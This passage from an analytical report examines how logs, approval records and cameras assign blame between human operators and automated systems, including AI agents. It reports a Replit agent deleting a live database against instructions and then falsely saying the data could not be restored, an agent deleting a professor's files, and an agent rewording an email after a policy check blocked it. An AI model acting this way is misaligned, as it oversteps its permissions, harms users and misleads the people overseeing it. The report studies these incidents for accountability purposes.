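The third source tests what investigators can recover when the logs are gone. A method called implicit execution tracing hides statistical signals in each agent's text, which someone with the right key can later look for. In groups of four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, its success rate fell to 22% to 24%. The alternatives they tested reached 4% at most, but the method's rate was still far too low to decide who was at fault. The method also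 works only if someone set it up in advance, and it can't show whether a person approved what the agent did.

### Whether an approval shows a decision

Suppose an agent emails a customer's private details to the wrong person, and the log shows that an employee approved the email. That approval may not be enough to show that the mistake was the employee's. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which a policy check blocked the agent's first version of an email, and the agent then changed the text and asked for approval. An employee who saw only the second version would not have known that the first had failed the check.

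The time a person spent on an approval is easier to measure than what they understood or whether they could realistically refuse. Some of the best public figures on approval time come from the American health insurer Cigna, although its system is much simpler than an AI agent.

Cigna uses a process called PxDx to check whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list of accepted reasons for a test or treatment. If it isn't, a company doctor signs the denial. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to deny 50 claims at a time.

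At that average, doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. They may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but even if they had spent no time on the rest, they could have given two minutes each to at most 1% of the claims.

Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors and that PxDx exists to pay doctors faster. It made several points:

- The software matches codes and does not use algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
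- It covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and patients have already had the treatment.
- Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process.
- Medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and have no incentive to deny them.
- The patient's doctor can submit a denied claim again with a corrected code, or appeal.

The 94% figure is relevant to whether PxDx is fair overall, but the 1.2-second average is for claims that doctors denied. Cigna gives no other figure in its reply for how long those reviews took. A second may be enough to confirm that a code is missing from a list, but the software has already done that. If the doctor adds no medical judgement, the signature shows little more than that the software ran.

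Reading a patient's medical record can change the decision on a claim. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's vitamin D test because it considered the test medically unnecessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision. An independent doctor then reviewed the patient's medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

A federal judge has considered whether such a signature counts as a decision. Patients sued Cigna, whose insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the view that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so it did not find that Cigna's doctors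 had worked this way.

The same order shows how a court can rely on a company's own records to decide whether a machine was involved. Cigna said that every PxDx denial produces a particular kind of letter and that it had no such letters for three of the patients. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but had no evidence of this. The judge accepted that PxDx had not handled the three patients' claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use.

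The rest of the case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a filing by both sides.

It is harder to tell from a log whether a person could practically have refused. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. A workload can make careful review impossible even if no one forbids it. In the oversight experiment by Faas and colleagues, the system restricted people's choices more openly, by removing options from the screen.

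A history of refusals can also help show whether the engineer was checking the agent's proposals. Suppose 1% of the proposals are harmful and the engineer catches every one. The engineer would refuse about 10 proposals in 1,000, and the chance of refusing none is about 1 in 23,000. If the log shows 1,000 approvals and no refusals, then either the agent is much safer than that or the engineer isn't checking properly. The employer could have seen this pattern before the accident, much as Uber could have watched its operators' footage.

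At a false alarm rate like the one in the Aegis test, an agent that makes 5,000 harmless calls a day would trigger 60 unnecessary warnings. An engineer who has correctly dismissed 59 of them may not read the next one closely. An approval record should therefore include how many other requests the person handled that day and how many deserved attention.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

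In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to stop making changes. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that the deletion was a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025).

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked, according to posts that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known its recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

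Lemkin could check some of what the agent told him. The missing data confirmed the deletion, and his earlier messages confirmed the instruction to stop, but no log could confirm that the agent "panicked". A language model asked to explain itself generates a reply that fits the conversation so far. This conversation included an angry user and clear signs of damage, so an apology with a humanlike reason fits well, whether or not it describes what caused the deletion.

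The agent in the PocketOS case also wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession may have been accurate, since an agent can compare its instructions with the record of its actions. But an investigator with the same record could make that comparison without relying on the agent. The confession also didn't help decide whether PocketOS should have left a powerful token in a file.

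An agent's confession can make it seem more clearly at fault than the evidence shows. In another case, a law professor asked an agent to renumber pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The agent blamed its "own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. That explanation is less useful than knowing which command the agent ran, why it had permission to delete the files and whether it asked first.

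Replit did not blame Lemkin. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Lemkin was a customer who had posted screenshots of the exchange, which made it difficult to argue that he had ordered the deletion. The AWS engineer was an employee, and Amazon held any similar evidence.

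### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers, respectively, to keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is relevant to whether an operator could really have refused.

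These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Many coding agents will probably fall outside the rules. An agent that repairs a spending dashboard is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that helps run critical infrastructure might.

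Six months is enough when the dispute starts immediately, as it did with Replit and PocketOS, but it may be too short for an injury claim. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data four years after the crash. A company that expects a lawsuit usually has a separate duty to preserve evidence, but it may delete the log before it learns that anyone was harmed.

The Act also leaves most of the log's contents open. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result. Article 12 has no equivalent requirement for other high-risk systems, so a company could arguably comply with a log that does not distinguish an operator's actions from an agent's.

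## Whether filming the operator is worth its cost in privacy

A machine's log can show that its operator did nothing, but it usually can't show why. A camera pointed at the operator often can, although it also records hours of ordinary behaviour that nobody will dispute. Trucking companies, airlines, railways and carmakers have argued about this trade-off for years. Most of their experience comes from vehicles that people operate directly, so it doesn't fully apply to people who supervise AI systems.

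### How often footage clears the driver

The most detailed figures come from a 2023 report on driver-facing cameras by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), a research body for the US trucking industry. The report used survey data from 2,100 drivers, legal experts and insurers, according to *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (Leslie, 2024). The table gives the legal experts' and insurers' estimates of how often footage had helped to clear a driver or show negligence, as reported in Truckinginfo's *How driver-facing cameras can help or hinder legal cases and insurance claims*.

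| Camera and type of dispute | Helped clear the driver | Helped show negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-facing, lawsuits | 49% | 39% |
| Driver-facing, insurance claims | 52% | 38% |
| Road-facing, lawsuits | 63% | 36% |

These are estimates, not counts of cases. The legal experts were defence lawyers, company lawyers and claims specialists, so most probably saw these disputes from the trucking company's side. Still, drivers have some reason to want a camera, since by these estimates footage cleared them more often than it incriminated them. In a separate survey reported by Automotive Fleet, more than one in five drivers said in-cab footage had cleared them.

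The survey doesn't show how much a driver-facing camera adds when the truck already has a road-facing one. Suppose road-facing footage clears the driver in 63 of 100 lawsuits and driver-facing footage does so in 49. If all 49 are among the 63, the driver-facing camera adds nothing. If the two results are unrelated, it clears about 18 of the remaining 37 drivers. The true number is probably towards the low end, because the estimates imply that road-facing footage failed to help either side in only one lawsuit in 100.

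A camera is likely to be more useful when the person is supervising automation. In an ordinary truck, the steering and braking already show much of what the driver did. An operator supervising automation may not touch the controls for several minutes, and the main question is then whether the operator was watching. Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* reported that the Ford driver in the San Antonio crash was looking at the car's infotainment screen seconds before impact. But that evidence was a record of where the driver was looking, which a car can store without keeping video.

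Cameras might also prevent crashes, though the evidence is weak. Most of the insurers in ATRI's survey said safety had improved by 10% to 45% among customers who installed driver-facing cameras. Companies that buy cameras may also train their drivers better, which would produce the same pattern. In June, ATRI was still recruiting trucking companies for a study that compares safety before and after installation (ATRI, 2026).

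Drivers dislike the cameras. Among 650 drivers who currently used one, the average approval score was 2.24 out of 10, according to ATRI. Approval was higher among drivers whose cameras saved footage only after a trigger such as hard braking.

### What people have done with the footage

In April 2023, Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared videos and images from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The images included the insides of customers' garages and a naked man approaching a car. The report, carried by The National as *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023), relied on interviews with nine former employees. Reuters had contacted more than 300 former employees, and more than a dozen agreed to answer questions anonymously, according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Customer Images*.

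The report is good evidence that the sharing happened, but not of how common it was. PetaPixel's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Images Captured by Customers’ Cars* (2023) noted that Reuters could not obtain any of the images and that some former employees said they had seen sharing only for legitimate work. The examples also seem to come from outward-facing cameras, but they are relevant to in-cabin video because Tesla's staff shared the images even though the company had promised to protect customers' privacy. Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to Tesla to ask why its policies and technical measures had failed to prevent this. A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action the day after the report appeared, according to Mollman's *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations* (2023).

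In trucking, several women drivers reported voyeurism and harassment by staff who reviewed their footage, according to Bulk Transporter's *ATRI identifies ways carriers can improve driver-facing camera approval* (2023). These few reports can't establish how common this is, but they show why a driver might object to a camera even after agreeing that crashes need investigating.

Discipline is harder to classify as a harm. Uber fired nine operators after its cameras recorded them breaking the phone rule, and other road users had an interest in that rule being enforced. Drivers have a stronger complaint when managers search hours of footage for minor faults. The legal experts in ATRI's survey also warned employers that labelling trivial behaviour an "incident" creates misleading evidence of negligence, which an injured person's lawyers can later use against the company.

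Footage can also reach the public before an investigation is complete, as the Tempe video did.

Other disputes concern software that analyses the driver's face. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's facial geometry, and truck drivers have sued camera suppliers for allegedly failing to do so. In 2022, a federal judge refused to dismiss one such claim, Karling v. Samsara. Under the Illinois law, a driver can win without showing that anyone misused the scan.

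### The dispute over cockpit cameras

Airliners record what pilots say but generally don't film them. In 2000, NTSB chairman Jim Hall urged the Federal Aviation Administration to require image recorders in commercial cockpits, according to The Jakarta Post's *Air India crash rekindles debate over cockpit video recorders* (2025). He did so after EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed with 217 people on board. The NTSB attributed the crash to the first officer's actions, while Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault.

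The NTSB has since argued that video would have helped investigate other crashes, including those of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Pilots' unions remain strongly opposed, and the FAA has its own privacy and security concerns, according to One Mile at a Time's *NTSB & Pilots At Odds Over Cockpit Video Recorders*. The Independent reported that the unions object on privacy grounds and also say the existing recorders already provide enough information to find the cause of a crash.

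Air India Flight 171 is a difficult case for that claim. The Boeing 787 crashed shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported a month later that the switches controlling fuel to the two engines had moved to the cut-off position about a second apart. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't.

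The data recorder therefore captured the change in the switches, and the microphones captured the pilots' reaction to it. Neither could show whether someone moved the switches by hand, or who it was. A camera aimed at the controls would probably have shown both, but not why someone moved them. Anthony Brickhouse, an aviation safety expert who acknowledged the pilots' concerns, said that video "would have answered lots of questions", according to The Jakarta Post.

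The Air Current, an aviation news site, predicted that the inquiry would take longer and be less conclusive without good video. An Australian investigation lends this some support, as investigators used cockpit video to establish that a pilot had been distracted before a fatal helicopter crash in 2023. The Independent's *Air India crash reignites decades-old debate* reported that the case had strengthened calls for cameras. Willie Walsh, the head of the main airline trade association, also supports them.

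The Air India pilots faced considerable intrusion even though no camera had filmed them. The brief exchange in the preliminary report prompted public speculation about suicide, which an Indian pilots' association condemned as reckless and unfounded. By July 2026, investigators had conducted a "psychological autopsy", an examination of a dead person's state of mind, according to CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). The court filing that disclosed it did not identify whom they had examined.

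Cockpit voice recordings have strong legal protection. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international aviation treaty, countries are not to release them for purposes other than accident investigation unless the appropriate authority finds that the benefits outweigh the harm. NDTV's *Draft Report On June 2025 Air India Crash Due In October* reports that Indian investigators cited these rules in telling the country's Supreme Court that they could not disclose the recordings. Live From A Lounge reported that the court declined to order the transcript's release.

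US law restricts the release of cockpit video as well as sound. The NTSB can publish relevant parts of a transcript, and a court can give the parties in a lawsuit limited access to a recording if they can't get a fair trial without it. Pilots would therefore have much more protection than truck drivers, whose footage an opponent can usually request through discovery. But the Air India case suggests that keeping the recording secret is only a partial remedy, because a single paraphrased exchange was enough to start the speculation.

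India told its Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the final report on Air India 171 needed another two to three weeks (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). If investigators can explain the switch movements without video, the unions' claim about existing recorders will look stronger.

### Cameras in passenger trains

US passenger railways must install the kind of camera that pilots have resisted. In October 2023, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* required cameras facing both the track and the crew, as Congress had instructed in 2015. Railways have until 12 October 2027 to equip every lead locomotive.

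eCFR's *Locomotive image and audio recording devices*, the current text of the rule, sets out what the crew-facing camera must do. It must cover everywhere in the cab that a crew member would normally be, along with the instruments and controls, and take at least five pictures a second. The recorder must hold at least the last 12 hours. Cameras may not film the toilet compartment, and the rule does not require sound.

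After a reportable accident, the railway must preserve the recording for a year, or longer if a federal agency asks. The railway may do its own analysis of the footage only if it keeps the original or an exact copy in secure custody. Anyone who deliberately alters a recording can be fined and barred from safety-related work. These rules address many of the problems with missing and altered evidence, but the employer still holds the recording.

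The rule does less for the crew's privacy. Railways may use the footage only for listed purposes, but these include investigating breaches of the railway's own operating rules and testing whether staff follow them. A train driver who never has an accident can therefore still be disciplined because of the footage. Installation is incomplete, so it is too early to tell whether the cameras have improved investigations enough to justify this loss of privacy.

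Freight trains are exempt from the camera requirement, an exemption the NTSB's chair criticised at the time. But many freight railways, including all the largest, had already installed cameras voluntarily, according to the Associated Press (2023). The federal list of permitted uses does not cover these cameras, so freight crews can be filmed without even those limits on how the recordings are used.

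### Europe's rule against keeping the data

New cars in the European Union must have systems that warn drivers who appear drowsy or distracted. To protect drivers' privacy, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires these systems to work in a closed loop, in which the car uses the data to decide whether to issue a warning. Under Article 6(3), the systems must "not continuously record nor retain any data other than what is necessary" for their purpose. Nobody outside the loop may ever have access to the data, and the systems must delete it immediately after processing it.

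The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out the detailed requirements for distraction warnings. The warning system tracks whether the driver is looking down, for instance at their lap or the centre console. It must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and after six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. In difficult conditions, it may wait another 1.5 seconds. The system may use a camera but may not identify the driver.

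A camera can warn a driver who looks away without storing any footage, so the safety benefit doesn't require a record. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the Tempe crash, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. A warning after 3.5 seconds of looking down would have come 2.5 seconds before impact. If she had then taken 1.5 seconds to react and braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph instead of 39.

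The drawback appears after a crash. Suppose a car hits a cyclist. The manufacturer says the driver ignored a distraction warning, while the driver says no warning sounded and they were watching the road. The car may have measured the driver's gaze throughout and concluded that they were inattentive, but the measurements no longer exist. The car's crash recorder is required to save emergency braking and lane departure warnings, but not distraction warnings.

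Even proof that no warning sounded would not show that the driver was attentive. At 130 km/h, a car covers 126 metres in 3.5 seconds, and a driver could look down for most of that distance without triggering a warning.

Deleting the data hurts whichever side has to prove its case. A driver who claims that the monitoring system was defective can't show that it misjudged them, and a manufacturer that wants to reduce an injured driver's compensation can't show that the driver looked away. A court also can't infer much from the manufacturer's failure to produce the data. In Dye's disclosure model, a missing record is suspicious when the holder probably had one, but here the law required the manufacturer to delete it.

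The deletion rule in Article 6(3) names only the drowsiness and distraction warnings. A manufacturer may let the distraction warning switch off while driver assistance is on, provided that the assistance system has its own suitable monitoring, and it's unclear whether the rule covers that monitoring too. Article 11 of the regulation separately lists the systems that check whether a driver is ready to take over from an automated car, and it doesn't include the same instruction to delete.

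General data protection law still applies to all of these systems, as it does to a camera that an employer adds to a vehicle. A manufacturer that wanted to save gaze data from driver assistance would have to work out whether it was allowed to. A clear exception for the last 30 seconds before a crash would remove that uncertainty and let the manufacturer keep the evidence most likely to matter.

### Ways to keep less, and what each one loses

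A camera can continuously record over old footage and save only what surrounds a trigger, for example the ten seconds before and after a hard stop or an alert. With three triggers in an eight-hour shift, it would save one minute of video out of 480. In ATRI's survey, 88% of the legal experts preferred this to continuous recording, partly for privacy and partly because a full recording gives an injured person's lawyers more examples of careless driving to find.

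A camera that records only when triggered misses the operator's behaviour over the rest of the shift. In Tempe, footage of that behaviour showed investigators that the operator had been looking down repeatedly, and it helped to show that Uber could have noticed. The trigger can also fail. Of the legal experts, 77% had seen at least one case in which a triggered camera missed critical behaviour, while 42% had seen a continuous camera capture something damaging.

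The car could save measurements, such as the direction of the driver's gaze or whether the hands were on the wheel, and discard the images. Nobody could then pass around embarrassing pictures of the driver. Ten measurements a second at eight bytes each would take up 2.3 megabytes over an eight-hour shift, compared with 7.2 gigabytes for video at 2 megabits per second.

Without a picture, an investigator would know where the driver's eyes were pointing but not what they were looking at. Ford's system had this limitation in the Philadelphia crash, and the NTSB asked the company to correct it in new cars. Investigators also need a picture to tell whether the software made a mistake.

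Another record can sometimes supply the missing information. In the freight yard, gaze data would show that the operator was looking down, and the tablet's log could show whether the screen displayed the delivery schedule or a game. But measurements can be more invasive than video in one respect, because a computer can use them to rank a thousand drivers by how often they look away, while a manager won't watch eight hours of footage.

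**Encrypting footage so that two parties must agree to open it.** The recorder locks each clip with a secret key and splits the key between, say, the employer and the operators' union. Suppose the key can be any number from 0 to 99, and is 58.

1. The recorder picks a random number, 91, and gives it to the employer.
2. It gives the union 67, because 91 + 67 = 158, which ends in 58.
3. To open the clip, the two add their numbers and keep the last two digits.

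The employer cannot learn anything about the key from its 91 alone, because every key from 0 to 99 is still equally possible. The same is true of the union and its 67. Real keys are far longer, but the recorder can split them in the same way.

The clip can be recovered in full if the employer and the union cooperate, but it is lost if either one loses its part of the key or refuses to help. A refusal would be visible, since both know the clip exists, and a court could order either party to hand over its part. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split the key into three parts so that any two are enough. If a regulator held the third part, neither the employer nor the union could block an investigation alone. The regulator would need rules on when to use its part, or the operator's protection would depend on the regulator's discretion.

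The legal experts advised trucking companies to keep footage of an incident until the deadline for a lawsuit passes, usually after two years, and to delete uneventful footage periodically. This works when everyone knows at once that something has happened. The company may lose the footage if an injury emerges later, or if a minor collision turns out to involve a fault in the automation. It also loses footage of earlier shifts that would show whether the operator had been dealing with false alarms for weeks.

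The drivers most often suggested using the footage only as legal evidence after a crash, according to FleetOwner's *ATRI identifies ways carriers can improve driver-facing camera approval* (2023). Leslie recommends turning the camera off when the truck is parked and limiting access to people who need it. These restrictions preserve all the evidence about the crash. However, a company that isn't allowed to look at footage before a crash can't correct the dangerous habits it shows, and after one it can truthfully say it didn't know about them.

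Leslie also suggests giving drivers access to their own footage. Only 40% of the legal experts favoured this, but it would not reduce the available evidence and would help an operator who needs to challenge the employer's account.

These measures work better together. For an operator whose main job is to watch, the vehicle could save gaze measurements and alerts throughout the shift, and pictures only around an alert or a sudden stop. It could encrypt both under two keys and delete them after a few months unless someone reports an injury. An investigator would still lack pictures of the operator's earlier glances, but could use the measurements to tell how often those glances happened. Any camera is harder to justify where the person steers and brakes constantly, because the controls already provide much of the same evidence.

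### Agent logs record the worker too

An engineer who supervises an AI agent can leave a detailed record of the working day without appearing on camera. An employer could use the log of instructions and approvals to see when the engineer takes breaks, or to compare staff by how quickly they approve requests.

Using the log this way could also make its approval times worse evidence of how carefully engineers read each request. Engineers who know that slow approvals count against them have a reason to click sooner. If fast approvals count against them, they can leave the request open for a minute before accepting it.

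Some of the designs for cameras would work here. A company could replace each engineer's name with a code and encrypt the list of names under two keys, so that managers could study the agent's mistakes without singling out a worker. It could also delete the approval times after a month but keep the agent's own actions for longer. A month would be long enough when an agent deletes a live database, which people usually notice within hours, but too short if the engineer approved a faulty payroll change that nobody discovered until the end of the tax year.

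## Whether the records push blame towards the person

Elish's moral crumple zone is partly a claim about how people assign blame, so researchers can test it. An experimenter can give two groups versions of an accident that differ in one detail and compare how harshly each group judges the operator. Researchers have run such experiments on automated cars, recorded interrogations and missed diagnoses. Collections of real incident reports offer a weaker test, because companies and journalists write most of the reports.

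### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) ran five studies on cars with two drivers. One drives, and the other watches and should step in if the first makes a mistake. Either can be a person or a machine. In the most important scenario, both make a mistake. The first driver heads towards a pedestrian, the second does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100, and in the first three studies they also rated how far each had caused the death.

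The table shows how much higher the person's rating was than the machine's when the two shared a car.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

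Participants judged the person more harshly in every study, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was smallest in the fifth study, which is the best guide to public opinion. Studies 4 and 5 used the same kind of article, so the choice of participants probably explains much of the drop from 10.7 points in study 4 to 2.6 in study 5.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, lists the average ratings from the first study. When a machine drove and a person supervised, the person scored 73 and the machine 57. A person supervising another person scored 74, and a machine driving under another machine's supervision scored 68. The driving machine's rating was therefore about 11 points lower when the supervisor was a person instead of a machine, while the supervising person's rating was almost the same whether a machine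 or a person drove.

This supports only part of Elish's argument. The operator shields the machine from blame, but does not receive more blame than a human supervisor normally would. The distinction may disappear in court, because shares of fault must add up to 100%. If jurors divided fault in proportion to the ratings, the supervising driver would get 56% in the first study and about 51% in the fifth.

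The pattern changed when only one driver made a mistake. In another scenario, the first driver correctly stayed on course and the second swerved into a pedestrian. The second driver scored 87 when it was a person and 84 when it was a machine, while the first driver scored below 20 in both cases. A record showing that the operator made no mistake should therefore protect the operator well.

A fuller record often shows that both the operator and the system made mistakes, which is a problem for operators. In the second study, a fully automated car that hit a pedestrian received a blame score of 76. The car received only 60 for the same behaviour when a supervising driver had also failed to act.

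A record might also help the operator by showing how little chance there was to react. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tests whether people take this into account. Each of the 250 participants read one of five versions of a crash in which a car drives itself for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately, which the driver fails to do. In one version, the driver has watched the road throughout. In the others, the driver is looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

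Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware of the road and less able to take over. But they did not hold a driver less responsible when they thought the driver was less able to avoid the crash. They also judged daydreaming about as harshly as reading the news, although nobody decides to let their mind wander. Overall, they gave the driver far more responsibility than either the car or its manufacturer.

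A distracted driver scored only about 10 points higher than an attentive one. Gaze data proving that an operator was watching the road might therefore help less than the operator expects. However, participants had only a short description. A jury might hear an expert explain how long a takeover takes, and could then give more weight to the driver's limited ability.

Other experiments have found that people blame the machine more. A study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University found that people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*. In the research that *The Double Standard of Ownership* describes, people tend to blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

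Some of this disagreement may arise because participants were asked to make different comparisons. Some judged a self-driving car against a human driver in a separate accident, while others divided blame between two drivers in one car. The relationship between the person and the machine may also matter. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants in which a person and a machine acted independently, in settings that included driving, medicine and the military. In the first two studies, participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and breaking a norm increased blame at least as much for a machine as for a person. The machine may receive less blame only when a person had the job of catching its mistakes, but these studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

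Real verdicts are hard to compare with any of this. The Key Largo jury assigned twice as much fault to the driver as to Tesla, but the driver had been reaching for his phone while pressing the accelerator. The jurors may simply have thought his mistake was worse.

### Where the camera points

A camera's position can change how viewers judge the person it shows. The best evidence comes from interrogations, which US police usually film from behind the officer, facing the suspect. In *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (2002), Lassiter, Geers and colleagues tested how this camera position affected 205 mock jurors, a mixture of students and other adults.

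The jurors watched a three-hour re-enactment of a real manslaughter trial, including a 30-minute confession that many experts believe the police had coerced. Two cameras had filmed the same performance, one facing the suspect and the other showing the suspect and the detective equally, in profile. Of the jurors who saw the suspect-facing version, 31% voted to convict, compared with 15% of those who saw both people.

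The judge also warned some jurors not to let the camera's position influence them, but the warning did not reliably remove the effect. In a second experiment, 42 adults discussed the case before voting. The conviction rate was 35 percentage points lower when the camera faced the detective than when it showed both people. Lassiter, Ware and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of the Camera Perspective Bias in Authentic Videotaped Interrogations*, later found the same bias with genuine police recordings.

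This is probably because viewers look for causes in what they can see. When the camera faces the suspect, the detective's pressure is mostly out of view. In-cabin video similarly shows the operator's face but usually not the road, the warning display or the hours in which the machine drove without a mistake.

The comparison with interrogations is limited because those jurors had to interpret whether a person had spoken freely, whereas whether an operator was looking at the road is a matter of fact. The camera's position is more likely to affect judgements about why the operator looked away and how careless that was.

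Research on police cameras is closer to in-cabin video because it concerns physical incidents. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent*, ran eight experiments with 2,119 participants. Participants who watched body camera footage of an incident judged the officer's actions to be less intentional than those who watched dashboard camera footage of the same incident. This was partly because body camera footage barely shows the wearer. An in-cabin camera shows the operator throughout, so by the same reasoning it should make the operator's actions look more intentional.

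Footage can also make a person look bad without helping to explain the accident. Police noted in their report on the Tempe crash that Vasquez appeared to "smirk or laugh" while looking down, according to azcentral's *Tempe police release report, audio, photo* (2018), but her expression has no bearing on whether she could have stopped in time.

Earlier interrogation experiments found that video showing both people equally led to much the same judgements as a transcript or an audio recording. A court could similarly watch synchronized recordings of the cabin, the road and the warning display side by side. This would probably work better than telling jurors to ignore the camera's position.

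### When the machine was right and the person overruled it

Some systems advise a person instead of acting. If the system stores its advice, a court can later see that the person had a correct warning and rejected it.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how this affects a medical lawsuit, as described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented cases, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but the AI's role changed. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

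| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist therefore did almost 20 percentage points worse with jurors when the AI had given a correct warning than when there was no AI. When the AI agreed with the radiologist and jurors knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, the radiologist did only about six points better.

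Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI gets everything right, so when they learn that it makes mistakes, they forgive a doctor who contradicts it. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, jurors may also have reasoned that if the AI rarely misses one, this bleed was unusually hard to see.

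Error rates matter because the jury in a lawsuit sees an unrepresentative case. Imagine an AI that flags 100 scans, 50 of which turn out to be healthy. A radiologist rejects 40 of the false alarms and one correct warning. Of those 41 rejections, 40 were right, but only the mistake will reach a court. The operator in the freight yard who had heard forty false alarms that morning would be in the same position. To judge either person fairly, a jury needs the history of warnings as well as the one that was right.

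The order of events also affects blame. In March 2026, the same group published a study in which 282 people judged the brain bleed case again. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also examined the scan before seeing the AI's result. The radiologist was wrong both times, but the record of a first reading was evidence of independent judgement.

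A similar record could help an engineer who approves an AI agent's commands. The software could prompt the engineer to assess the risk before it displays the agent's assessment, and save both assessments. This would take time, as a second reading does in a hospital.

Stored advice can also change what people do before anything goes wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because it will count against them if they disagree and are wrong. Patients may then have unnecessary tests, and an operator who follows every warning to avoid blame provides little oversight.

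### Where the machine's share of blame goes

A court can't make an AI system pay, so jurors who blame one have to reassign its share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They gave each of 199 Americans two of four invented cases involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then divided it again after learning that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault.

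In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the blame. When they had to reassign that blame, they moved some of it to the user or the victim instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the cases in which they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure.

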